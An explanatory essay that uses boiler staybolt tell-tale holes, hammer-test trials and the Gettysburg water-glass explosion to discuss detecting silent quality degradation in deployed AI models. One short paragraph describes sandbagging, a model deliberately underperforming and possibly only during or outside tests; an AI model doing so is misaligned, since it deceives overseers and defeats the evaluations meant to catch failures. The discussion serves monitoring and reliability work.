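# Boiler staybolt tell-tales and the detection of silent degradation in deployed AI

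## Failures that leave a system looking normal

A staybolt is a short rod that ties the wall of a steam boiler's firebox to the boiler's outer wall, a few inches away, so that steam pressure cannot push the two apart. When one staybolt breaks, the boiler usually goes on holding pressure. The gauge reading and the engine's pull stay the same, and the break is hidden in the water space between the walls. The US Federal Railroad Administration's regulation *Broken staybolts* (2002) allows a steam locomotive to stay in service with up to four broken staybolts, as long as no two are within 24 inches of each other.

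AI models can also fail inconspicuously. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard benchmark by nearly 30% without producing an error or warning. Given an arithmetic problem about a food order, the model answered $29 when it ran on Hugging Face's software, which served as the reference. On the faulty vLLM, it answered $100 and laid out its working just as neatly. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause, a mistake in the mechanism that limits how much of the preceding text some layers of the model use.

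In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), Nancy Leveson compared the exploding boilers of the nineteenth century with the software that was then taking control of dangerous machinery. Leveson argued that engineers had fitted safety valves and fusible plugs before they understood why boilers burst, and that software engineers were repeating the mistake. Leveson does not discuss staybolts. This report draws the comparison between staybolts and AI models, and the evidence may not support it.

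### Hidden failure and silent degradation

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a study that United Airlines carried out for the US Department of Defense, calls a function hidden if its loss will not be "evident to the operating crew during the performance of normal duties". Some hidden functions are idle until an emergency, like that of an engine's fire extinguisher. Others work all the time and give no sign when they stop, like that of a fire detector, which is silent both when there is no fire and when it has failed. A staybolt is like the detector because it carries load whenever the boiler is under pressure, and nothing in the cab changes when it breaks.

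Silent degradation is a deployed model's loss of quality while it keeps answering without errors or warnings. It overlaps with hidden failure, but Nowlan and Heap hold that a hidden failure can have no direct adverse effect, because the effect would reveal it. One broken staybolt fits that description, since it does no harm until other bolts break too. From the first hour, a degraded model harms whoever relies on the $100 total, even if neither the operator nor the customer knows it. The hidden time, which runs from a failure to its discovery, is therefore a period of risk with the boiler and of actual loss with the model.

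When a program crashes, it stops or returns an error, and someone can act on it. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), a study of the software that runs language models, found that over 35% of bugs show up as something other than a crash. A team that watches only for crashes would miss these bugs.

Some silent failures involve no decline. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six nonexistent cases that ChatGPT had generated, and Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, treats the episode as a failure that the lawyer's own checks could not reveal. The failure was silent, but it counts as degradation only if the model had earlier been reliable at citing cases, and Bajaj does not suggest that it had. Detecting degradation requires comparing a model's present and past performance, while a model that was never good enough needs better testing before release.

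Deliberate underperformance, which researchers often call sandbagging, is harder to identify from the outside. The model retains an ability but, for strategic reasons, gives answers that fall short of it. A software fault lowers quality whether or not anyone is running a test, but sandbagging may appear only during tests or only outside them, so a method that reliably catches faults can still miss it.

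### Why redundancy hides failure

Engineers often give a machine more parts than it needs so that it keeps working when one fails, but this also hides the failure. Nowlan and Heap give the example of certain aircraft elevator controls, which pitch the nose up or down by moving hinged surfaces on the tail. The controls have an inner and an outer shaft, and either can do the job alone, so the pilot feels no difference if one fails.

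An aircraft might have two parts, A and B, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a flight, a very high rate that Nowlan and Heap chose for illustration. If both work at takeoff and fail independently, the chance of losing both on that flight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If A has already failed unnoticed, only B has to fail for both to be lost, so the chance rises a hundredfold to 0.01, or 1 in 100. The aircraft handles exactly as before, but its safety margin, the amount of further loss it can absorb, has shrunk.

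Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003) gives a plainer industrial case. Two pumps run side by side, and the valve meant to stop liquid flowing backwards through one of them sticks open. The fault has no noticeable effect while both pumps run. When that pump stops, liquid flows back through it and the fault becomes apparent.

The airline arithmetic is probably too optimistic for staybolts, because it assumes that B's chance of failing stays the same after A fails. The bolts around a broken staybolt must support its share of the wall as well as their own. That would explain why the federal rule limits how close together broken bolts may be as well as how many there may be, and why it requires inspecting the adjacent bolts whenever a broken one is removed.

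It is less clear how far this applies to AI. A model may work alongside people who correct it. If the model in a claims office made more and more mistakes, staff could fix them and keep sending out correct letters for months while their spare time disappeared. That would be redundancy in the boiler-maker's sense. But many models answer the public directly, with no staff to take up the load. In those cases the loss is hidden because answers can become less correct while staying fluent. They keep their grammar, layout and confident tone, which are what a reader can judge at a glance.

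### How a deployed model gets worse

Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs a model receives or in the right answers to them, while the model itself stays the same. Suppose an agency uses a model to estimate house prices from past sales. If the model was trained on suburban houses and the agency starts sending it city flats, the inputs have changed, which is data drift. If mortgage rates rise and the same house now sells for less, the right answer has changed for an identical input, which is concept drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) also lists label drift, a shift in the mix of the model's predictions, and notes that it rarely occurs alone.

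Faults in the serving software, the programs that run a model and deliver its answers, can do the same damage even when nothing in the world has changed, as in the Gemma 3 case. Gu and colleagues examined 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked valid but scored worse on benchmarks. The causes ranged from the scheduling of requests to the low-level code that does the arithmetic. In about 19% of cases, rounding errors in low-precision numbers caused the problem without any logical mistake in the code. Such faults leave the model's stored weights unchanged, so comparing the weights before and after would not reveal them. Users of Claude, Anthropic's model, also experienced two declines in quality, in 2025 and 2026.

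Another such failure is hidden capability loss, in which a system loses a particular ability but neither overall scores nor ordinary use reveal it. Bajaj cites an experiment in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. The drop may not have mattered to a user who wanted one correct answer, but a user who wanted ten different drafts of an advertisement would have lost most of the system's usefulness.

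### Why a deployed model often has no labels

Catching these failures by continuing to score the model requires labels, which are the correct answers for each case. Developers mostly lack labels after release. As *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts it, "A deployed system does not observe accuracy". They have labels before release because they test on cases whose answers they already know.

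Labels are often late or missing for practical reasons. A house may sell months after the model valued it. A bank that refuses a loan on a model's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Many labels exist only if someone pays an expert to produce them, and two experts may well disagree about a summary or a piece of advice. People also tend to consult a model when they do not have the answer themselves.

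According to Nowlan and Heap, an observer can detect a failure only if they are in a position to see it and have a standard by which to recognize it. People can't see a broken staybolt because the break is inside the boiler, and a hole in the right place solves that problem. A model's user can see a wrong answer but lacks a standard for recognizing it as wrong, and more visibility does not by itself supply the correct answer.

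Ordinary monitoring of computer systems does not help much here, because it tracks things like response times, error rates and whether the service is up. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that all of these can look normal while the predictions get worse.

### Inspection, proxy signals and tell-tales

Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent failures, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them, typically weeks to months later. The sample is small and includes only failures that eventually became public, so it is a poor guide to how common silent failures are, but it gives some idea of how long they can stay hidden.

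The oldest remedy is periodic inspection, in which someone checks the part on a schedule whether or not they suspect a fault. On steam locomotives, an inspector taps each staybolt with a hammer and judges it by sound or feel. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of antique machinery, quotes a federal requirement to do this at every 31-service-day inspection. If inspections come at an interval T and a break is equally likely at any moment, a perfect test leaves it hidden for T/2 on average. Real tests miss some breaks. The magazine retells trials on 13 locomotives, published by Charles McShane in 1899, in which hammer testing found 440 broken or partly broken staybolts and drilling into the bolts then found 619 more, so the hammer had caught about 42%. If a test catches a fault with probability p each time, the average hidden time is T(1/p − 1/2), which at 42% is nearly two full intervals.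 This estimate is optimistic, because a partly broken bolt that sounds whole once will probably sound whole at the next inspection too. The AI counterpart is the known-answer test, in which an operator sends a running system an input with a known correct response. It covers only the abilities the operator thought to test.

A continuous proxy signal lets an operator monitor a model without waiting for labels. The signal might be the model's stated confidence, the consistency of its answers or the amount of drift in its inputs, and it is useful only if it moves with accuracy. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over a long conversation while the stability of its replies, one such signal, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. There is also little evidence from real deployments. Of the 78 sources on monitoring methods or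 tools in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live production.

A tell-tale is a feature built into a part so that the part's own failure produces a sign people can notice. A drilled staybolt has a small hole in its outer end that leaks once the bolt cracks. This works without anyone choosing when to test the bolt or relying on a statistical relationship, because the crack itself opens a path for the steam. The failure stays hidden only until someone looks at the outside of the boiler. Software has tell-tales for some faults. For example, a program that receives a word where it needs a number will often stop and report an error. But a food order wrongly totaled at $100 instead of $29 triggers no error, because both are well-formed outputs.

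## The drilled staybolt and how it reports a crack

The main barrel of a locomotive boiler holds pressure well because it is round, so the pressure stretches it evenly. The firebox, the steel box at the back where the fuel burns, has flat walls that would bulge under pressure without staybolts. Boilermakers screw each bolt through threaded holes in the inner and outer plates, then hammer its ends over to seal the threads and form heads (Stone, 1994, *Description of Construction and Inspection Procedure for Steam Locomotive and Fire Tube Boilers*). A large locomotive can need several thousand staybolts.

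### Why staybolts crack near the outer wall

The inner plate faces the fire, so it gets hotter than the outer plate and expands more. The plates shift sideways relative to each other, and a bolt gripped at both ends has to bend. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company reported that the shift sometimes exceeded a quarter of an inch, in an article reprinted in McShane's *Locomotive Up to Date* (1899). The bolt bends one way as the boiler heats and back as it cools, and after enough repetitions it cracks. Bending also keeps exposing fresh iron to the water, which rusts it. Elsewhere in McShane's book, the inventor of a boiler cleaner adds that cool feed water runs along the outer plates and widens the temperature difference.

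The bending probably does more damage than the steady pull of the steam. For a bar clamped rigidly at both ends, the standard formula for the bending stress at each end is 3EDδ/L², where E is the stiffness of the metal, D the bar's diameter, L its free length and δ the sideways shift. A one-inch staybolt measures about 7/8 inch at the base of its threads. If it spans five inches of water and E is about 28 million pounds per square inch (psi), a shift of a hundredth of an inch produces about 29,000 psi. The steam's pull on the same bolt, at a typical pressure and spacing, produces about 5,300 psi. Real plates give a little, so the actual bending stress is lower than the formula's result. Halving the bolt's length quadruples the bending stress for the same shift, which is why short bolts are damaged most.

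By this reasoning both ends should crack equally often, but the Hartford article reports that the break almost always comes at the outer end, close to the plate. It tentatively attributes this to builders making the inner plate thinner. The thin plate buckles slightly and relieves the inner end of the bolt, while the stiff outer plate holds the outer end firmly.

Engineers also tried to prevent the cracks. A committee of the Southern and Southwestern Railway Club recommended bolts with a thinner middle, so that they would flex along their whole length instead of at one end. Hartford reported that the bolts in one group of locomotives had given much trouble until the owner fitted thicker ones with thinned middles, and that none of the replacements had broken by the time of the report. Neither set was drilled, so the report covers only breaks that other methods could find.

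### What the hole does, and what it misses

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Staybolts* (2002) requires a tell-tale hole in the outer end of every staybolt shorter than 8 inches, except flexible bolts, which have a movable joint. The hole must be 3/16 to 7/32 inch wide and at least 1 1/4 inches deep. FindLaw's *Telltale holes* (2025) gives the same dimensions for the rule as of January 2025.

The crack starts on the surface of the bolt, just inside the outer plate, and works inward. Nothing escapes at first, because solid metal still separates the crack from the hole. When the crack reaches the hole, boiler pressure drives water through the hole and out of the head of the bolt. Much of the water may flash into steam as it emerges, since it is far above its normal boiling point. The leak also shows which bolt is cracked, something no gauge in the cab could do.

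The hole works because staybolts nearly always crack in the same place, and because the pressure that makes a broken bolt dangerous also pushes water out through it. A tell-tale for an AI model would likewise need a part of the system that the fault reliably affects, and something that makes the effect visible to an observer whenever the model is in use.

The hole has to pass through the outer plate before it can meet a crack on the far side. If the plate is half an inch thick, a 1 1/4-inch hole reaches roughly 3/4 inch beyond it. A hole that stopped inside the plate would stay dry even if the bolt broke just past the end of the hole. The 1911 steamboat regulations, as quoted in Farm Collector, set the reach directly by requiring a 1/8-inch hole that extended at least half an inch beyond the inner surface of the plate. For bolts with a thinned middle, today's federal rule requires the hole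 to continue past the curved shoulder and into the thin part.

The hole runs down the center because a crack can begin on any side of the bolt, and the center is equally far from every side. Removing metal there also weakens the bolt least. A 3/16-inch hole in a one-inch bolt reduces its resistance to a straight pull by about 3.5%, the square of the ratio of the hole's diameter to the bolt's, and its resistance to bending by about 0.1%, the fourth power of that ratio. Some engineers objected that drilling weakened the bolt where it tended to break. Hartford accepted that the hole slightly raised the risk of breakage but thought the warning worth far more. The small loss in bending strength supports that judgment.

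A shallow crack doesn't leak because it hasn't reached the hole. In a bolt 7/8 inch across at the base of its threads, a crack must cut through about 0.34 inch of metal to reach a 3/16-inch hole. If the crack's front is straight, it has by then severed more than a third of the bolt's cross-section. A wider hole would leak sooner but would weaken the bolt.

The standard hole also misses cracks beyond its tip, in the middle of the bolt or at the firebox end. Hartford thought these cracks were rare and attributed them to flaws in the metal. A hole through the full length of the bolt can detect them, and when a railroad replaces a broken bolt of 8 inches or less, the federal rule requires either such a hole or one at each end. The general rule doesn't require holes in longer bolts. A blocked hole may not leak even when the crack reaches it.

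### How one break loads the next bolt

Each staybolt supports the patch of wall around it. As *The Locomotive Of Today* explains, bolts set 4 inches apart each support 16 square inches of plate. At 200 psi, each bolt carries 200 × 16 = 3,200 pounds. McShane lists a Pittsburg & Western passenger engine with one-inch bolts at this spacing and a working pressure of 180 psi, or 2,880 pounds per bolt.

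Suppose one bolt breaks completely and its four nearest neighbors take up its load equally. Each neighbor's load rises by a quarter, from 3,200 pounds to 4,000. A bolt between two broken ones gains 800 pounds from each and carries 4,800. The table converts these loads into stress for a one-inch bolt, ignoring the small loss of metal to the hole.

| Broken bolts next to it | Load on the bolt | Stress at the base of the threads |
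|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 lb | about 5,300 psi |
| One | 4,000 lb | about 6,700 psi |
| Two | 4,800 lb | about 8,000 psi |

According to Stone, the American rules for locomotives allow at most 7,500 psi in a staybolt. On these figures, the bolt exceeds that limit only after a second neighbor breaks.

Equal sharing among four bolts is a simplification. The plate also passes some load to bolts further away, and how much depends on its stiffness. A neighboring bolt that is already cracked has less metal to carry its share. The calculation also leaves out bending. A stress of 8,000 psi does not mean the bolt will snap, because designers set the allowable stress well below the metal's breaking strength.

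Each bolt that breaks adds to the load on its neighbors, so one failure can start a cascade. Bolts close together may also crack at about the same time, because the same movement of the plates bends all of them. Stone mentions a "breaking zone" in the firebox where builders often fitted flexible bolts to allow for this movement. The load from a broken bolt may therefore pass to the bolts most likely to be cracked already, and a cracked bolt that would have lasted for years beside sound neighbors could fail much sooner.

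The federal limits on the number and spacing of broken bolts fit this reasoning, although the regulation contains no rationale for them. The limit of four covers the firebox together with the combustion chamber, an extension of the firebox that some locomotives have. On a large flat wall with bolts every 4 inches, about 110 other bolts lie within 24 inches of any one bolt. If that bolt breaks, a second break among those 110 takes the locomotive out of service. The distance rule is much stricter than the four-neighbor calculation requires, which leaves a margin for load that spreads beyond those four neighbors and for undetected cracks.

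Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a leaking tell-tale counts as a broken bolt even if the bolt still holds. Operators must replace any broken bolt they find during the regular inspection, held every 31 service days, at that inspection, and they have 30 calendar days to replace one they find between inspections. A crew therefore does not have to judge how serious a leak is before acting on it.

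### Hammering against drilling

A bolt that has broken right through sounds different from a whole one when struck with a hammer. In the two-person version of the test, one inspector holds a sledgehammer against the inner end while the other taps the outer end. If the bolt is broken, little or none of the blow reaches the sledge. In doubtful cases, according to the Hartford article, an inspector would rest a metal punch against the bolt and hold the other end between the front teeth to feel for very faint vibrations.

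The hammer test works better when the boiler is under pressure. Farm Collector explains that without pressure, the two halves of a broken bolt can touch and transmit the blow as if the bolt were whole, while pressure pulls them apart. Stone recommends at least 50 psi of water pressure, both for hammering and for looking at the tell-tales. If the boiler contains water during the test, the federal rule requires much more, at least 95% of the boiler's maximum working pressure. It also allows inspectors to test without pressure if they drain the boiler first.

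T. A. Lawes ran the trial on 13 locomotives that Farm Collector credits to McShane, and described it to the Railway Master Mechanics' Association. Hartford quoted Lawes's account, and McShane reprinted it. Lawes had an inspector mark every broken staybolt he could find with a hammer, then had workers drill all the staybolts in the firebox and test them under water pressure. On the first locomotive, the inspector marked 39 bolts, all of which were broken, and drilling revealed another 50. Lawes examined them and found that the 39 had broken all the way through and the other 50 only partway.

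After 12 fireboxes had given similar proportions, Lawes tried hammering under boiler pressure with a helper holding on at the other end, but the results were no better. Three inspectors took turns on the last locomotive, knowing that drilling would follow and taking as much time as they wanted. They found four broken bolts, and drilling revealed 46 more.

| Locomotives | Found by hammer | Added by drilling | Hammer's share |
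|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39 | 50 | 44% |
| Eleven in between | 397 | 523 | 43% |
| Last | 4 | 46 | 8% |
| All thirteen | 440 | 619 | 42% |

The comparison is fairly convincing because the inspectors gave their judgments before anyone drilled. However, Lawes already favored drilling and did not explain how the locomotives were chosen. The totals are probably a poor guide to how many bolts were broken on American railroads in general.

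They do show how much hidden damage a working boiler could contain. The 13 locomotives averaged 81 broken or partly broken bolts each, against today's numerical limit of four. In the last locomotive, the hammer test found only four, so by that test alone it would have met the limit. The test missed the other 46 because they still had enough intact metal to carry a hammer blow.

*The Locomotive Of Today* rates the hammer test more highly, claiming that examiners become so skilled that they "rarely pass a defective stay". Both accounts could be sincere. When a boilermaker takes out a bolt that an examiner has marked, everyone can see whether it is broken, and on Lawes's first locomotive every marked bolt was. When an examiner passes a cracked bolt, it stays in the boiler and nobody learns of the mistake. An examiner could therefore build up a long record of correct calls while missing most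 of the partial breaks.

### How long a break stays hidden

The formula for average hidden time has two parts. A broken bolt waits half an inspection interval, T/2, for its first test. If each test has the same chance p of catching the break, it takes 1/p tests on average, which adds 1/p − 1 full intervals after the first:

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

If staybolts are tested every 31 service days, the federal interval, a perfect test leaves a break hidden for 15.5 days on average. The average rises to about 59 days at the hammer test's overall detection rate in Lawes's trial (440 out of 1,059, or 41.5%). At that rate, one broken bolt in five would go undetected through three inspections in a row.

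These are service days, which the Federal Railroad Administration's *Inspection and Maintenance Standards for Steam Locomotives* (1999) defines as days on which the locomotive has a fire in the firebox and steam above atmospheric pressure. Days spent warming up and cooling down count too, so a weekend locomotive can use three service days for one day of running. The wait can still be long in calendar time. In a notice, the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) reports that EBT 16, a narrow-gauge locomotive, should accumulate 250 more service days by April 2029, or roughly 90 a year. At that rate, 59 service days would take about eight months.

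The formula underestimates the hidden time of partly broken bolts, because repeated misses are not independent. Lawes's results suggest that such a bolt can keep passing the hammer test until it breaks completely. Its hidden time is closer to G + T/2, where G is the time the crack takes to finish cutting through the bolt. Lawes did not measure G. If it were 200 service days, the average hidden time would be 215.5 days, and inspecting twice as often would shorten it by less than eight days. Under the independent-chance formula, inspecting twice as often would halve it. Known-answer tests for an AI model have the same weakness if the operator always sends the same questions, because a fault that doesn't affect those answers will pass every round.

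The 0.415 may be too high, since Lawes could count only cracks that had reached the drilled hole. Both tests missed shallower cracks, so the 1,059 does not include them. If there were another 300, the hammer's share would drop to 32% and the average hidden time would rise to about 80 service days. At the last locomotive's rate of 8%, the average would be 372 service days. The hammer did far better on complete breaks alone, and the 15.5-day figure is probably about right.

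A tell-tale speeds up detection only after the crack reaches it. If someone checks the outside of the firebox every service day and never misses a leak, the formula gives an average delay of half a day from that point. The 1999 rule requires an inspection each day a locomotive is offered for use, so someone has a regular chance to look. The regulators also trust full-length holes enough to relax the hammer test. At the 31-service-day inspection, inspectors can leave brickwork in place over staybolts with these holes, though they must still check the bolts whenever someone removes the brickwork for another reason.

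### What tell-tales did for safety

Lawes believed that drilled or hollow bolts would prevent many of the explosions that investigators attributed to unknown causes. Drilling spread slowly. Hartford wrote that Wilson Eddy of the Boston & Albany Railroad had made the earliest trial it knew of about 22 years before, and that most railroads still did not drill their bolts.

Congress passed the Locomotive Boiler Inspection Act in February 1911, and it took effect that July. The Federal Railroad Administration's 1999 history says boiler incidents then declined sharply, but gives no counts. In his address *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913), McChord, one of the federal commissioners responsible for railroad safety, said it was still too early for figures on explosions.

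Even a well-documented fall would be hard to attribute to the tell-tale, because a railroad that began drilling staybolts in 1912 was probably changing much else about its boilers. The Act made it illegal to run a locomotive in interstate commerce with an unsafe boiler, created 50 inspection districts with a federal inspector in each, and led to a national set of inspection rules. McChord thought the Act had already made railroads look after their boilers better and retire many that fell below the new standards.

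Many explosions may also have had nothing to do with broken staybolts. Stone describes how low water can destroy a boiler whose bolts are all sound. If the water falls below the top plate of the firebox, the plate overheats, bulges and pulls at its bolts. It may then rupture, and the hot water behind it bursts out as an explosion. Thick scale or mud on the plates can also overheat them. The Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993) attributes early boiler explosions to poor maintenance and improper operation and inspection, without separating staybolt failures from other causes.

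Accident records provide better evidence for automatic couplers than for drilled staybolts. Before Congress required automatic couplers, railroad workers stepped between cars to join them by hand. McChord reports that coupling accidents killed or injured 9,008 employees per million locomotives and cars in 1893, when fewer than a quarter had automatic couplers, and 1,323 per million in 1911, when all of them did. Other changes may have contributed, but these figures cover the kind of accident that the coupler was meant to prevent. Comparable evidence for staybolts would be a yearly count of explosions that began with a broken bolt, with drilled and undrilled boilers listed separately. Neither McChord nor the Federal Railroad Administration's histories provide one. The best evidence for the tell-tale is still Lawes's trial, which measured how many cracks each method found, not how many explosions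 drilling prevented.

Such a count would require investigators to tell which failure came first, and that can be difficult even with the wreckage in front of them. In July 2001 a steam traction engine exploded in Medina, Ohio. The sheriff's report concluded that one of the stays supporting the top of the firebox appeared to have broken before the explosion. Bruce Babcock, writing in Farm Collector, could find no break of the usual kind in the report's photographs. He suspected that the plate had pulled away from the stay years earlier, and that an old repair weld had failed this time.

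## Blocked indicators: plugged staybolts and the Gettysburg water glass

A leaking tell-tale means a crack has reached the hole, but a dry one can mean that the bolt is sound or that something has blocked the hole. Suppose a firebox has 1,000 drilled staybolts, and cracks have reached the holes of 20 of them. If dirt blocks a tenth of the holes at random, about 18 of the 20 still leak, and the crew knows the boiler needs work. If hard water has blocked all 1,000, none of them leaks, and the firebox looks the same from the outside as if every bolt were sound.

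### Dirt, nails and wasps

In 1906, a report on flexible staybolts read at the Master Mechanics' convention in Atlantic City advised against tell-tale holes because they cost money and engineers disputed their reliability. John Livingstone replied in a letter, published in Marine Review as *Hollow Stay Bolts* (1906), and agreed that their reliability was in doubt. At a railroad shop in Sunbury, Pennsylvania, he had seen about a dozen broken bolts removed from an engine a few days earlier. They had given no warning because dirt had partly filled their holes and set so hard that it felt like metal when he tried them.

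Livingstone's remedy was the hollow staybolt, which has a hole through its full length. He was openly defending the makers of hollow bolts, and his evidence is thin. He cites one engine, built in 1892, whose hollow bolts were all free of sediment after 14 years. He also cites a superintendent with 350 to 400 locomotives who had stopped examining his hollow bolts because "the holes are always open", but someone who no longer examines the bolts is unlikely to find a blocked one. The dozen bolts at Sunbury show that drilled holes could become blocked, but nobody in the dispute reported how often this happened.

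People also blocked the holes deliberately. Marine Review's *Applies Also to Marine Boilers* (1903) reprints an article signed J.A.B., whose writer also favored hollow bolts. On one railroad, J.A.B. counted 36 broken bolts on an engine less than a year old, with wire nails and file points stuck in the holes. The engineer said he had reported the breaks, but admitted putting in the nails himself after watching a boilermaker do it. The master mechanic said these engines came in at night and left before morning, and he had no night staff to repair them.

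The tell-tales on that engine had worked, but the crew plugged them with nails because that was quicker than replacing the bolts. J.A.B. argued that nobody could do this to a hollow bolt, because plugging its outer end would send the steam out of the inner end into the firebox and put out the fire. J.A.B. also expected that when a boiler with plugged tell-tales exploded, the railroad would blame low water and an engineer who was no longer alive to dispute it. If that happened often, accident records would understate the number of explosions that began with staybolts.

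Insects can block the holes too. Bruce Babcock writes in Farm Collector that he has seen locomotives with mud-dauber wasp nests in every tell-tale, and that according to one source the nests can sometimes withstand the steam. This is plausible because steam at 200 psi pushes on a plug in a 3/16-inch hole with a force of only about 5.5 pounds. If the mud fills the hole to a depth of 1 1/4 inches, it needs to stick to the sides with only 7.5 psi to stay in place.

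### Counting a blocked hole as a broken bolt

Regulators first responded by telling railroads to keep the holes open. In *Louisville & N. R. Co. v. Hughes* (1912), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio quotes an Ohio rule of 1910 that tell-tales "must not in any case be plugged" and a federal rule of 1911 that they must stay open at all times.

The early federal rules also limited how many plugged bolts a boiler could have. As reprinted in Farm Collector, they required a boiler to be taken out of service if it had two adjacent bolts "broken or plugged", three within a circle four feet across, or five anywhere. J.A.B.'s engine would have exceeded the last limit seven times over. In its *Interpretations, Rulings, and Explanations* (1921), the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railroads, ruled that "plugged" included holes that had been riveted over or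 never drilled. It also ruled that any leaking, plugged, riveted-over or missing tell-tale counted as a broken staybolt.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Inspection and Maintenance Standards for Steam Locomotives; Proposed Revisions* (1998) moved this principle from the commission's interpretations into the regulation. It is now paragraph (c) of 49 CFR 230.39, the federal rule on broken staybolts. Paragraph (d) forbids closing the holes of broken bolts by welding, forging or riveting. Grand Canyon Railway read this as a blanket ban on plugging leaking bolts and objected. The agency replied in 1999 that the rule banned only certain methods. A bolt plugged by another method would still count as broken.

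Under this rule, putting a nail in a leaking hole no longer improves a boiler's record. Any doubt also counts against the operator. A locomotive with a wasp nest in every hole would be far over the limit even if none of its bolts had cracked, and it would have to stay out of service until someone cleared the holes. Such a false alarm is easy to correct, because digging out mud takes much less work than replacing a bolt.

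The rule works only if someone notices the blockage. An inspector can see a nail, but might not see hard dirt deep inside a hole without probing it. The National Board (2014) publishes a US boiler inspection code, and staybolt text on its agenda lists plugged tell-tales among the defects that inspectors must look for. The federal rule on broken staybolts contains no instructions for finding plugged tell-tales.

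### Flexible bolts under caps

A flexible staybolt has a ball at its outer end that turns in a socket, so the bolt can tilt as the plates move. A cap over the ball keeps the boiler tight but hides the end of the bolt. The Heritage Railway Association's *Boiler Stays* (2026), a British guide, warns that scale, the mineral crust left by hard water, can stop the joint from moving freely. The bolt would then bend more like a rigid one, with its end still hidden under the cap.

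*Flexible staybolts with caps* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002) gives operators two ways to check these bolts. They can remove the caps at every fifth annual inspection and look for breaks. If a bolt has a hole running its whole length and into the ball, they can instead leave the cap on, provided they show "by an electrical or other suitable method" that the hole is open all the way. For example, a technician could insert an insulated probe whose bare tip completes a circuit only when it touches clean metal at the far end.

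The operator must then close the firebox end of the hole with a fireproof porous material, which keeps out dirt but lets out steam or water if the bolt breaks. This deals with blockage better than an order to keep holes open, because it tests the signal's path and then protects it from later blockage. The porous material could presumably clog too, so the test would need repeating.

Removing the caps is laborious, and regulators have lengthened the interval between removals several times, from 18 months to two years by 1921 and to every fifth annual inspection in the current rule. In 2026, according to a Federal Railroad Administration notice, the owner of EBT 16 asked for two more years, partly because the cab and running boards make the side of the firebox hard to reach. The locomotive had run 265 service days since its last fifth annual inspection, and the owner expected it to run 250 more.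 The total of 515 is more than 16 times the interval between hammer tests of ordinary staybolts. The owner said that no flexible bolts had broken, and credited its water treatment and maintenance. The notice does not explain how the owner checked bolts under caps.

### The Gettysburg explosion

The best-documented case of a blocked boiler indicator involves a water gauge, not staybolt tell-tales. On the evening of June 16, 1995, locomotive 1278 was pulling 310 passengers near Gardners, Pennsylvania, when the crown sheet, the top plate of its firebox, overheated and gave way. Steam and burning coal blew into the cab. The engineer suffered third-degree burns over 65% of his body, and both firemen were seriously burned. No passengers were hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board established in *Steam Locomotive Firebox Explosion on the Gettysburg Railroad near Gardners, Pennsylvania* (1996)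 that the cause was low water.

The crew had two ways to check the water level. The main one was the water glass, an upright glass tube connected to the boiler above and below the waterline, so that the water in the tube should stand level with the water in the boiler. The backup was a set of three gauge cocks, small valves at different heights on the boiler. If water comes out of an open cock, the water in the boiler is at least that high.

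About ten minutes before the explosion, the train stopped at the foot of a grade to take on a helper engine. A leaking valve was wetting the rails and making the wheels slip, so the first fireman shut off the pump that fed the boiler. He testified that he turned it on again once the train was moving. The second fireman testified that it was still off when he took over at the top of the grade, and the NTSB believed him. The locomotive had climbed about two miles under heavy load without replacing the water it boiled off. Steam pressure fell from about 230 psi to 175, but the firemen were not worried, because the water glass still showed a normal level.

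Investigators found that hard scale had closed 75 to 85% of the passages between the glass and the boiler. It had also blocked the lowest gauge cock completely and the middle one by half, while the highest was clear. This pattern matches how long each cock spent under water. The lowest, which a crew needs most when water is short, was always submerged and so collected the most scale. The firemen said they had not tested the cocks.

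The engineer had signed forms certifying that the passages were cleaned every month. He later admitted they were not, and experts agreed that so much scale could not have formed in a month.

### Why a steady reading was a warning

Water in a moving locomotive's boiler surges back and forth, and the level in an unobstructed water glass moves with it. One expert told the NTSB that the level normally moves about 4 inches, give or take 2. The firemen had seen it move only half an inch to an inch and were not concerned. The expert called such a small movement "a serious indication of an obstructed glass".

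The grade should have given the crew another clue. When a locomotive climbs, water runs toward the back of the boiler, where the glass is, so the reading should rise, but they said it stayed at half full. Either the boiler held much less water than it had at the bottom of the hill, or the glass was wrong.

A narrowed passage explains why the water in the glass moved so little, but probably not why it stood at the wrong level. In a simple model, the glass fills or drains at a rate proportional to the difference between its level and the boiler's, with a time constant τ. If the boiler water surges with period P, the movement in the glass is smaller by a factor of √(1 + (2πτ/P)²). Reducing 4 inches of movement to between half an inch and an inch takes a factor of 4 to 8, so τ must be roughly 0.6 to 1.3 times P, or about two to four seconds for a surge every three seconds. A glass that slow would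 still follow a gradual fall closely, reading too high by at most 0.04 inch if the boiler lost 6 inches of water in ten minutes.

Something else must have held the level up, and the NTSB suggests two possibilities. Loose flakes of scale may have drifted into the narrowed passages and blocked them, perhaps completely. Or violent boiling may have piled up water at the back of the firebox, where the instruments connect, so they showed more water than there was over the crown sheet. Government tests begun in 1919 had documented this effect, known as a false head.

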